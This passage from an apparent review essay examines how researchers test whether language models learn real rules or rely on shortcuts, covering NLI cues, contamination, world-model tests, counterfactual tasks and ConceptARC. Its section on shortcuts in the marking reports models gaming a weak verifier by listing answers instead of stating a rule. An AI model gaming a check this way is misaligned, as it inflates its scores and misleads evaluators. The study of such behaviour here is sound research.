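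Each model was scored on how much of its above-chance accuracy it kept without nouns. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that did train on MNLI, fell from 87.8% to about 73%. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. The seven language models that answered directly kept between 36% (Mistral Large 3) and 70% (OLMo 3 32B). On ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to produce sentences that fooled strong models, the same seven kept only 14% to 29%. Size made little difference, since a version of OLMo 3 with less than a quarter of the weights kept 68% on MNLI, compared with 70% for the 32B version.

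MNLI's cues may explain this. Its contradictions contain words like "not" unusually often, and removing the nouns leaves these words in place. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Perhaps reasoning makes a model less dependent on such cues, but the evidence is from one model on 400 items per task.

### Test items seen in training

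Another possible explanation is that the models had seen MNLI before. If a test's items and answers are in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can recall the answers as the lookup table did for the lists of numbers. Recall can work on every item of a test and on nothing else. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models did better on public mathematics tests than on equivalent unpublished ones. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the public examples.

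Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could measure exposure directly for the OLMo models because OLMo's developers publish the training text. They searched it for 13-word sequences from the test items. Sequences from the first sentence or passage appeared for 72% and 71% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, but for only 21% in MNLI. Sequences from long second sentences appeared for 1% to 4% of items in either dataset. The training text therefore contained much of the material from which people had written ANLI, but very few of the test items themselves.

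If memorisation explained the result, the models should keep more of their accuracy after the deletions on items with familiar text. The researchers made 80 comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar items, and only seven showed a clear difference, not all in the same direction. They also wrote 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which no model could have seen. When they deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its cues. When they deleted the cue words instead, the advantage reversed. This is good evidence that cues explain the result, but it doesn't show how much contamination adds to ordinary scores on other tests.

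Outsiders cannot do such a search for most commercial models. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) explains why exposure to test problems is even harder to detect after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a recent kind of training. In this training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and successful attempts are made more likely. Exposure usually shows up as an unusually high probability for the text of the test, but this sign no longer works because the model learns from its own attempts. The paper proposes a method that needs only samples of a model's output, and reports that it reliably distinguishes problems used in such training from other problems.

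### Shortcuts in the marking

This kind of training has also introduced a shortcut that BERT could not have learned, because models can now exploit weaknesses in the program that marks their answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. A simple marking program checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the task, so a list saying that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east and so on also passes. Helff and colleagues therefore marked every answer a second time after renaming the trains, which makes the list fail but does not affect the rule about red cars.

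Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed only the first check, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting gave 83, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. On the hardest 250 tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and gave a list instead of a rule, sometimes in disguise, for another 184 (74%). The simple marking program would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% on these tasks.

To test whether the marking could cause this behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a small OLMo model that differed only in the check used for the reward. In the copy trained with the simple check, the rewards from the two checks began to diverge about halfway through training and were about 3.5 points apart, out of 10, by the end, while the copy trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap.

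### Did the model use the shortcut?

Every model that Helff and colleagues tested could have used the list of trains, but GPT-4o never did and GPT-5 hardly ever did. The simple check would have badly overstated GPT-5 nano's ability but given GPT-5 an almost correct score. Similarly, the hand-written rules reveal a weakness in Zorro but don't show how BabyBERTa got its answers. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that language models use such rules, but they think the possibility is hard to rule out.

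A model may also fail to learn a shortcut that is present in its training data. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained agents that could search the web or run code, and added an irrelevant tag to the factual questions, where searching helps. When the same tag later appeared on grade-school mathematics problems, needless searches rose by 39.2 points. A matching tag on the mathematics problems in training had almost no effect on needless use of code. The agents had improved steadily on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics, which may be why only the first tag had much effect.

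To show that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need to find errors that the shortcut would produce. Yang and colleagues looked for such errors by training models on examples where a planted signal always agreed with the right answer, then testing them on examples where the signal was no longer reliable. Models that had learned from written-out steps often gave the answer that the signal indicated.

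In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models further, controlling which sentence pattern went with which topic. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly when the sentence followed the usual pattern for its topic, but only 40% when it followed a pattern that belonged to another topic. Replacing key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", hardly lowered the model's accuracy if the pattern stayed the same.

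They report similar drops for GPT-4o, but call this result speculative because they don't know what GPT-4o was trained on. For models whose training they did not control, they counted a sentence pattern as belonging to a topic if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as foreign if it had not. This sorting could produce a drop even if the model doesn't link sentence patterns to topics, because a model will tend to do worse on reworded versions of questions it has already got wrong.

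## How much can better output tests reveal?

McCoy and colleagues found BERT's word-overlap shortcut by writing a better test and scoring only the model's answers, as before. Helff and colleagues detected the lists of train directions in the same way. The problem may therefore be weak tests, and perhaps a good enough test could show from outputs alone whether a model has learned the rule.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues worked out what such a test would have to check. They considered rules that can be described by a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with fixed moves between them. Many board games have this form, and so does a street map, where the states are intersections and the moves are turns. Earlier researchers had trained models on records of games and checked whether each model's most likely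 next move was legal.

### Legal moves without a board

A model can come close to passing that check without keeping any record of the state. In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. Now take a "model" that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random. It can't make an illegal move until some column fills up. If each column holds 1,000 discs, there are 1,001⁷ possible states, and no column is full in 1,000⁷ of them, or 99.3%. A test of legal next moves would therefore rate this model as very close to having learned the game.

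Vafa and colleagues also prove a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They define a model as recovering the rules if, after any legal opening, it can generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones. They prove that this holds if and only if, after every legal opening, the model gives some probability to each legal next move and none to any illegal one. The first condition implies the second because a single move is a sequence of length one. The second implies the first because a sequence is legal exactly when each move in it is legal at the point where it is played, so a model that is right about every next move is also right about every sequence.

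So checking single moves is enough if the check is exact and covers every state. The random player goes wrong on only 0.7% of states, but those are the only states in which the rules forbid any move. The proposition supports output testing in principle, but we can conclude very little from it about scores that are only close to perfect.

A better test has to check more than the next move. Suppose two boards differ only in column 3, which has room for two more discs on one and five on the other. Every column is open on both, so the legal next moves are identical. But playing three discs in succession in column 3 is legal only on the second board. If a system like this has no redundant states, the Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. Such a sequence may be hard to find by chance. For one pair of boards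 in the paper, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. A language model gives almost every continuation some tiny probability, so they count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each step in it a probability above 1%.

The compression test checks whether a model treats two different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same state. For each pair of sequences, the test samples 30 continuations that the model generates after the first, then checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. Thirty samples can miss a discrepancy, so the score is, if anything, too high.

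For the distinction test, the researchers take two different states and list the shortest continuations that are legal from the first and illegal from the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after a sequence leading to the first state and rejects after one leading to the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts and rejects in this pattern that are actually legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

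The random Connect-4 player accepts every continuation in every state, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has a recall of zero. Researchers therefore need both measures. Together, the tests narrow the gap between the tested cases and all cases because they target continuations on which rival rules differ. They do not narrow the gap between a function and the method that computes it, since a lookup table with a row for every state would pass both.

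### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained on directions through Manhattan. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route became a line of text giving the start, the destination and a series of compass directions, and the training data did not include the map. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes, one on 31 million that were shortest under simulated traffic, and one on 91 million that took legal turns at random.

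For start and destination pairs not in the training data, the models generated valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every next turn was legal, and a simple readout of the models' internal numbers gave the correct current intersection more than 90% of the time. The new tests gave different results.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
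|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest in traffic | about 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random turns | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first two models' scores need a caveat because their training routes contained only turns on a shortest path, so the generating rule was not "take any legal turn". A model that had learned the real rule perfectly could reasonably give many legal turns a probability below 1%. This caveat does not apply to the third model, which still failed to treat matching histories alike in half the cases. When the compression test covered only the next turn, the third model passed every time. Its faults appeared only in longer continuations, which the usual test does not cover.

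Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes from each model and drew the street map those routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. The third model's map had some streets running in directions that contradicted their labels and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers then added errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model made them, and drew a map from those routes. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors by a model with the right map do not explain the result.

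A test with detours showed the practical consequences. At each turn, the researchers used a set probability to decide whether to replace the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. This is a fair test even of the shortest-route models, since anyone with a map can plan a new route from wherever a detour ends.

| Training routes | Valid with no detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% |
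|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random turns | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 symbols, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of them. Nearly a third of the first model's routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a route fail. The third model coped well until the researchers replaced three turns in four, and even then 74% of its routes were valid. An incoherent map evidently matters less for some purposes than the drawing suggests.

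Good results on these tests can also be evidence that a model has learned the rule. Vafa and colleagues examined two models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. The two scored about equally on the older tests. But the championship model scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, while the other scored 98% and 100%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of each model's moves with random legal ones, the championship model finished a legal game 5% of the time and the other 97%. The second model's outputs alone are strong evidence that it tracks the board. Other researchers have looked for evidence of this tracking by reading board positions from inside such models.

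The same tests work, in a rougher form, on general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. Qwen 1.5 110B did best of the eight, at 53%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current models, but it is still useful to test whether a model that solves a puzzle also keeps track of what the clues allow.

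Both tests require the researcher to already have the true rule, written out as states and moves. That is easy for Othello and Manhattan but not for most tasks people use language models for.

### Teaching the model something new

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's laws give the same predictions and can also be used to solve problems that Kepler's method cannot, such as calculating how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases another test on this difference. If a model has learned the structure behind its training data, that structure should help it learn a related task from a few examples.

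They call their method the inductive bias probe. In the simplest case, the rule has a finite number of states and the new task has yes/no answers. The researchers randomly assign each state a 0 or a 1 and make a small dataset that labels each input with its state's number. They fine-tune the model on this dataset, which means training it a little further, and record its answers to new inputs. They then repeat the procedure, starting from the original model, with new random labels. The experiments used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

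Several ways of extending such a dataset may respect the states equally well, so accuracy is not the right measure. The researchers compare the answers to pairs of inputs instead. If m is the fine-tuned model and x and x′ are two inputs, the two scores are averages over all the datasets:

```
R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)) when x and x′ are in the same state
D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) when x and x′ are in different states
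```

R-IB is high if, on new tasks, the model gives the same answer to inputs that share a state, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes between different states. A model that always answers 1 gets a perfect R-IB score and the lowest possible D-IB score. Since the labels are random, even an ideal model gives two different states the same answer half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores to run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

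In one of their examples, a walker on a line with five positions can step left, step right or stay. After training on sequences of steps, all five kinds of network they tried made only legal predictions, so they scored equally on the test of legal moves. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, while the LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

This design narrows the second gap, between a function and the way a model computes it, because models that give the same outputs can give different ones after further training, as Reizinger and colleagues pointed out. But the answers after fine-tuning are still only outputs, so they can't fully establish how the model computes the function.

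### Orbits without gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the coordinates of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to continue these sequences. On unseen solar systems simulated the same way, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

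They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find which law the model's predictions followed. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. In another, it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

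The search itself could find the right law. Vafa and colleagues ran it on predictions from a simple method that averages the two known cases with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. The search returned Newton's law for all five samples.

A search for a formula always returns one, even when the numbers are disorderly. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that no simple law fits the transformer's predictions than that the transformer contains five laws. Vafa and colleagues say only that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

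A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so its coordinates may not contain everything needed to calculate the force. The researchers therefore gave the model two true force values from each test system, which should have been enough to determine the part of the law that stays constant along an orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search still returned a wrong law, in which the force is proportional to m₁/eʳ.

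What these models learn instead may depend on what their training rewards. In Othello, two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a model that only has to predict legal moves has no immediate need to tell them apart. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one Othello model to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. In the probe, too, all the fine-tuned Othello models were more likely to give two boards the same answer if those boards had the same legal moves.

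A model can score low on the probe even though training taught it something useful about the board. The Othello transformer did no better on the probe than an untrained network of the same design. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to say which colour had more discs, the Othello transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other network 75.4%.

Large language models are trained on text that states Newton's law many times, but most of their force predictions were poor in a small test by Vafa and colleagues. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, a planet's position at 450 moments and ten true force values, and asked them to predict the rest. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Because the test covered only five solar systems and left the quantity unlabelled, it is weak evidence about what the models can do with physics. It does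 suggest that a model can have a law in its training text and still fail to recognise where the law applies.

### When does a model compute forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure to three features of its design.

The first was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's internal codes for the bins matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network that can't work out distances accurately is unlikely to work out a force that depends on distance. Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the model continuous numbers.

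Continuous numbers brought a second problem. The model continues an orbit from its own predictions, and small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training addressed this by teaching the model to continue sensibly from slightly wrong positions. With the right amount of noise, continuous numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

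Even these improved models did not compute forces precisely when they had a long history to work from. In the internal numbers of a model that could use the last 100 positions, Liu and colleagues found the measurements of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (R² about 0.998) and the force less exactly (about 0.9). When they limited a model to the last two positions, they found the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less exactly (about 0.9). Two positions a short time apart give the planet's location and velocity, which are enough to calculate its motion with Newton's laws, but they are too few to determine an ellipse from geometry alone.

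The ellipse-fitting model made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, so anyone choosing by output accuracy would pick Kepler's method over Newton's. In the data, each planet orbits alone around a fixed sun that always has the same mass. Continuing the ellipse and calculating the force both give the right position for every such orbit. The methods would give different answers only in other situations, for instance if a second large planet pulled the first one off its ellipse. This is a physical example of the second gap, and detecting it required evidence from inside the model.

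The result shows that transformers can learn Newtonian structure from orbits if the designer makes that structure easier to use than the alternatives. This weakens one reading of the earlier study, that they cannot learn it at all. But the fixed solar mass makes this problem simpler than the original, and limiting a model to two positions builds in part of the answer. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know in advance how many positions to allow.

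### Familiar tasks under changed conditions

Outsiders can't retrain most large language models or write down every state of the tasks people give them. But they can change the conditions of a familiar task and see whether the model still performs well. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, which were leading models at the time, in this way on 11 tasks.

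One task was adding two-digit numbers. In ordinary base 10, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a carry is worth nine, 35 + 48 is 84. Both sums involve adding columns and carrying, so a model that has learned the general procedure should manage both, while one that has mainly learned sums in base 10 should do worse in base 9. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start.

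A model might get base-9 sums wrong simply because it missthe instruction to use base 9. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added to each task an easier question that depends on the same changed condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, and the right answer after 18 is 20. A model that gets this right but the sums wrong has at least registered the change.

On most tasks the models did better than chance under the changed conditions, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. That seems right, though lack of practice may account for part of the drop. A person who fully understands carrying will also make more mistakes in base 9, and those mistakes would reflect a limit on performance rather than competence in Firestone's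 sense.

Testing under changed conditions narrows the first gap, because it covers cases that ordinary tests leave out. It also gives a little evidence about the second gap. If a model uses one procedure for both base 10 and base 9, its scores in the two bases should rise and fall together, whereas scores based on separately stored sums could differ by any amount. But equal scores would not prove a shared procedure, since a model could have learned to add well in each base separately.

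The figures for those four models are weak evidence about current ones. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports how well six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked out the long-range consequences of imaginary changes to the world. All six were far from perfect, and they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. But the questions have no matching versions under normal conditions, so the scores don't show how much accuracy a model loses when the conditions change.

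### Families of easy questions

A test can also vary a question without changing the rule. Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026, with questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

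Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They could get at least one prompt right in every family of prompts. When the score required consistent success across a family, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the lowest score among twelve representative models was 18.6%.

This pattern could come from a shortcut that works for one picture of mugs and fails for another, or from rare errors unrelated to the variant. If a model is right 97% of the time on each prompt and its errors are independent, it gets all four prompts in a family right 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%. Such errors alone could explain most of the drop for the best models. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat each prompt many times and see whether the errors recur on the same variants.

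Two other features of the exam affect what its scores mean for rule learning. The designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam deliberately collects weak spots rather than sampling easy questions in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual questions, and a model that misreads a picture may apply the right rule to the wrong objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, which fits this explanation.

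The exam therefore narrows the first gap, but only for cases close to each question. It is meant to measure reliability, for which the cause of an error hardly matters. A company that wants to automate a task needs to know that the fourth version of a request will work as well as the first.

### Rules that no training text contains

All the tests so far look for failures. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for successes that a shortcut would have trouble producing. They challenged the claim that language models only reuse superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They invented languages whose correct sentences would be very improbable as ordinary text, and described the rules in words without sample output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without written reasoning.

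In the simplest task, a model had to write a story in a language built from pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model could produce these pairs just by echoing its prompt, so the researchers also showed it the same pairs and asked for an ordinary English story. With GPT-4o, rare pairs made up about 57% of the letter pairs in a typical story in the invented language and 0.2% in the English one. OLMo and Qwen showed the same contrast. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, did not clearly distinguish the two requests.

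Another rule required the models to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. The added verbs were often close in meaning to the originals, as one would expect if the models were following habits from ordinary text. When the researchers specified that the second verb should be unrelated, the added verbs became less similar to the originals in every model.

The hardest tasks required translating between two invented languages. In one task, the endings *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz* mark past, present and future in the first language, but future, past and present in the second, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, and Qwen with written reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. A second version replaced the letters with numbers and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters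 with the prompt. On this version, Qwen with reasoning had a median overlap with the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are very unlikely to have recalled the answers. The successes are good evidence that at least some models can apply an abstract rule to unfamiliar material, and GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026. Performance fell steeply without familiar letters, which suggests that, for most of these models, the ability still depended heavily on the form the answer had to take.

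Tasks like these narrow the first gap by ruling out all the rival explanations that depend on familiar sequences of words. They don't identify the method that a successful model used, and Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that plausible output does not reveal the mechanism that produced it. The tasks also test a different skill from induction, because the prompt contains the rule. A model that can translate with seventeen stated constraints might still fail to work out any of them from a page of translated sentences.

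## Do models that answer correctly also state the right rule?

One way to find out which rule a model has found is to ask for it. A rule statement is the rule a model gives, in words or code, when someone asks what governs the examples. It covers every case, not just the one the model answered. If a model answers [11,11,7] to [3,4,7] and then writes "add 7 to the middle number", a researcher can see the mistake without having thought of testing [3,4,2]. Explanation-based evaluation scores these statements instead of the answers, or as well as them.

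Researchers have found everything from a close match between correct answers and correctly stated rules to almost no match. The result depends a good deal on the puzzles and on how the researchers question the models. Because models that answer correctly don't always state the right rule, checking the rule as well can be worth the extra work.

### Grid puzzles with an answer and a rule

Beger and colleagues collected both answers and stated rules on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a new grid to change in the same way. The designers made 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and intended them to be easy for people. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC, a test of abstract reasoning on which AI companies regularly report scores.

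The study tested three 2025 models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They received each puzzle either as an image or as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. They had to return a rule and a finished grid in one reply, and in some runs they could also write and run Python programs. The human answers and rules came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images.

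A grid counted as correct only if every cell matched. The researchers judged the rules themselves and sorted them into three grades. An intended rule captures the puzzle designer's idea, an unintended rule fits all the example pairs in some other way, and an incorrect rule fails on the examples themselves. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them by size, and "return the second smallest value if multiple values exist". This rule fits the examples and produced the right colour. But the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, so renumbering them could break the rule without changing the puzzle.

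One researcher graded each rule, a second checked the grade, and the group discussed any disagreement. To test the grading, four people independently graded the same 192 rules. Pairs of graders agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so differences of a few points between models don't mean much.

With text and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. With tools it got 75.6%, and about 27% of those correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Without tools the share was higher still, at about 32%. For people it was about 7%. The published percentages for o3 with text and tools work out to these numbers of puzzles:

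| o3's stated rule | Correct grid | Wrong grid | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 35% |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 | 0% |

o3 almost always got the grid right when it stated the intended rule, but only about half the time when it stated an unintended one. It stated unintended rules for 61 of the grids it got wrong, more than half of the total. In those puzzles, the examples fitted more than one rule, and o3 stated one that the designers had not thought of.

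The comparison with people is weaker than the figures of 27% for o3 and 7% for people suggest. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to grade. Without those, the human figure rises to about 9%. If all the missing or unclear rules were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the data can't rule it out. People also saw pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people who worked from digits might use some of the same shortcuts. They reply that they are questioning the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction, and o3's rules count against that assumption whatever people would do.

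Nobody collected people's rules for their wrong grids, but LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, reconstructed some for the original ARC puzzles. They started from a program that carries out the correct rule, had a language model propose small edits, and kept every edited program that exactly reproduced a person's wrong grid. They found such programs for 49% of the wrong attempts they considered. Of these attempts, only 1.7% matched a program that also fitted all the examples, and another 20.9% matched one that fitted some of them. So people may rarely make o3's frequent mistake of finding a different rule that fits all the examples. However, the method searches only close to the correct program, so it would probably miss a rule as odd as sorting colour codes.

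Individual results also vary from run to run. Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, as text and without tools. The overall rates hardly changed, but a model's rule got the same grade all three times on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. We can therefore say that o3 produces shortcuts at a certain rate, but not that it has a particular shortcut for a particular puzzle.

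Beger and colleagues ran only a preliminary test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, and it did not involve rule statements. They replaced the ten digits in the public ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". Accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers suggest that the model has become too closely fitted to the digits and may be using numerical shortcuts. Alternatively, strings of punctuation may be harder to work with, as base 9 is harder than base 10 even for someone who understands carrying. In either case, the usual score overstates how well GPT-5.2 solves the same puzzles in a different notation.

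### Right rules with wrong answers

When the puzzles were images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but the rules they stated worsened much less. The table compares the share of all 480 puzzles for which each model produced a correct grid with the share for which it stated an intended rule. All the models had tools.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
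|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The difference was even larger for o3 without tools, which got 5.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for about 30% of the puzzles. The models misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Such mistakes appeared in 49% of o3's gradable replies to images, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

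On the text tasks, o3's output grids were about 20 percentage points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models stated the intended rule about equally often. Part of Claude's deficit came from formatting, because the researchers counted a grid as wrong if it was not in the requested form. When they accepted other forms, Claude's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 59.2% with tools and from 60.2% to 72.5% without them.

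Psychologists who study children call obstacles like these task demands, meaning features of a test that make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish task demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it is still a test of arithmetic. Turning the sums into a story adds a task demand, because a child who can do the sums may fail to understand the story.

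Hu and Frank tested open language models on the same kinds of problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form. For grammar, the more demanding form asked the model which of two sentences is more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs". The less demanding form only compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, as BLiMP normally does. For reasoning problems, the more demanding form required the model to produce an answer, while the less demanding form checked whether it gave the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The models did better on the less demanding forms, and the difference was largest for smaller or less trained models. A small model can therefore fail a test that a large one passes even if both have learned the grammar.

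On this view, having to read an image and write out every cell hid some of what o3 could do on ConceptARC. But stating a rule also takes more than using it, as with speakers who can't describe their own grammar. A model that answers correctly but describes the rule badly may therefore be using the right rule rather than a shortcut. A low score for rule statements, like a low score for answers, may understate what the model can do.

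The opposite combination, a good rule and bad answers, also occurs in tasks without images. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose rules for several kinds of puzzle. A separate program applied each rule to the examples, and GPT-4 then revised the best one based on its errors. One of the puzzles, MiniSCAN, gives 14 example commands in an invented language with their translations. After up to three rounds with five candidate rules each, the program could use GPT-4's rules to translate every new command correctly in 85% of the tasks. When GPT-4 applied the rules itself, that figure dropped to almost zero.

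Qiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to translate the commands directly, without stating a rule. It got 61.7% of the individual commands right but never got all the commands in a task right. They argue that a model following the underlying rule should solve the cases in a task consistently, so a gap between the two scores suggests that the model reached some correct answers another way. This check is useful and easy to run because it needs only the answers, but it isn't conclusive. A model that had the right rule but often made mistakes in applying it would show the same gap, and GPT-4 was evidently bad at applying these rules.

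Even giving a model the rule doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. One version of the prompt told the model to assume that they are, read from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer.

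### Lists with a known rule

People can dispute what counts as the intended rule in ConceptARC, and whether the designer's rule should be the standard at all. There is less to dispute when a program generates the rules. Li and colleagues built the rules of the MIRAGE puzzles, including the B + C rule, by combining five operations: adding entries, copying them, swapping them, multiplying and shifting them, and filling places with a constant. They gave models five examples and asked for the rule in one task and the answer to a new case in another.

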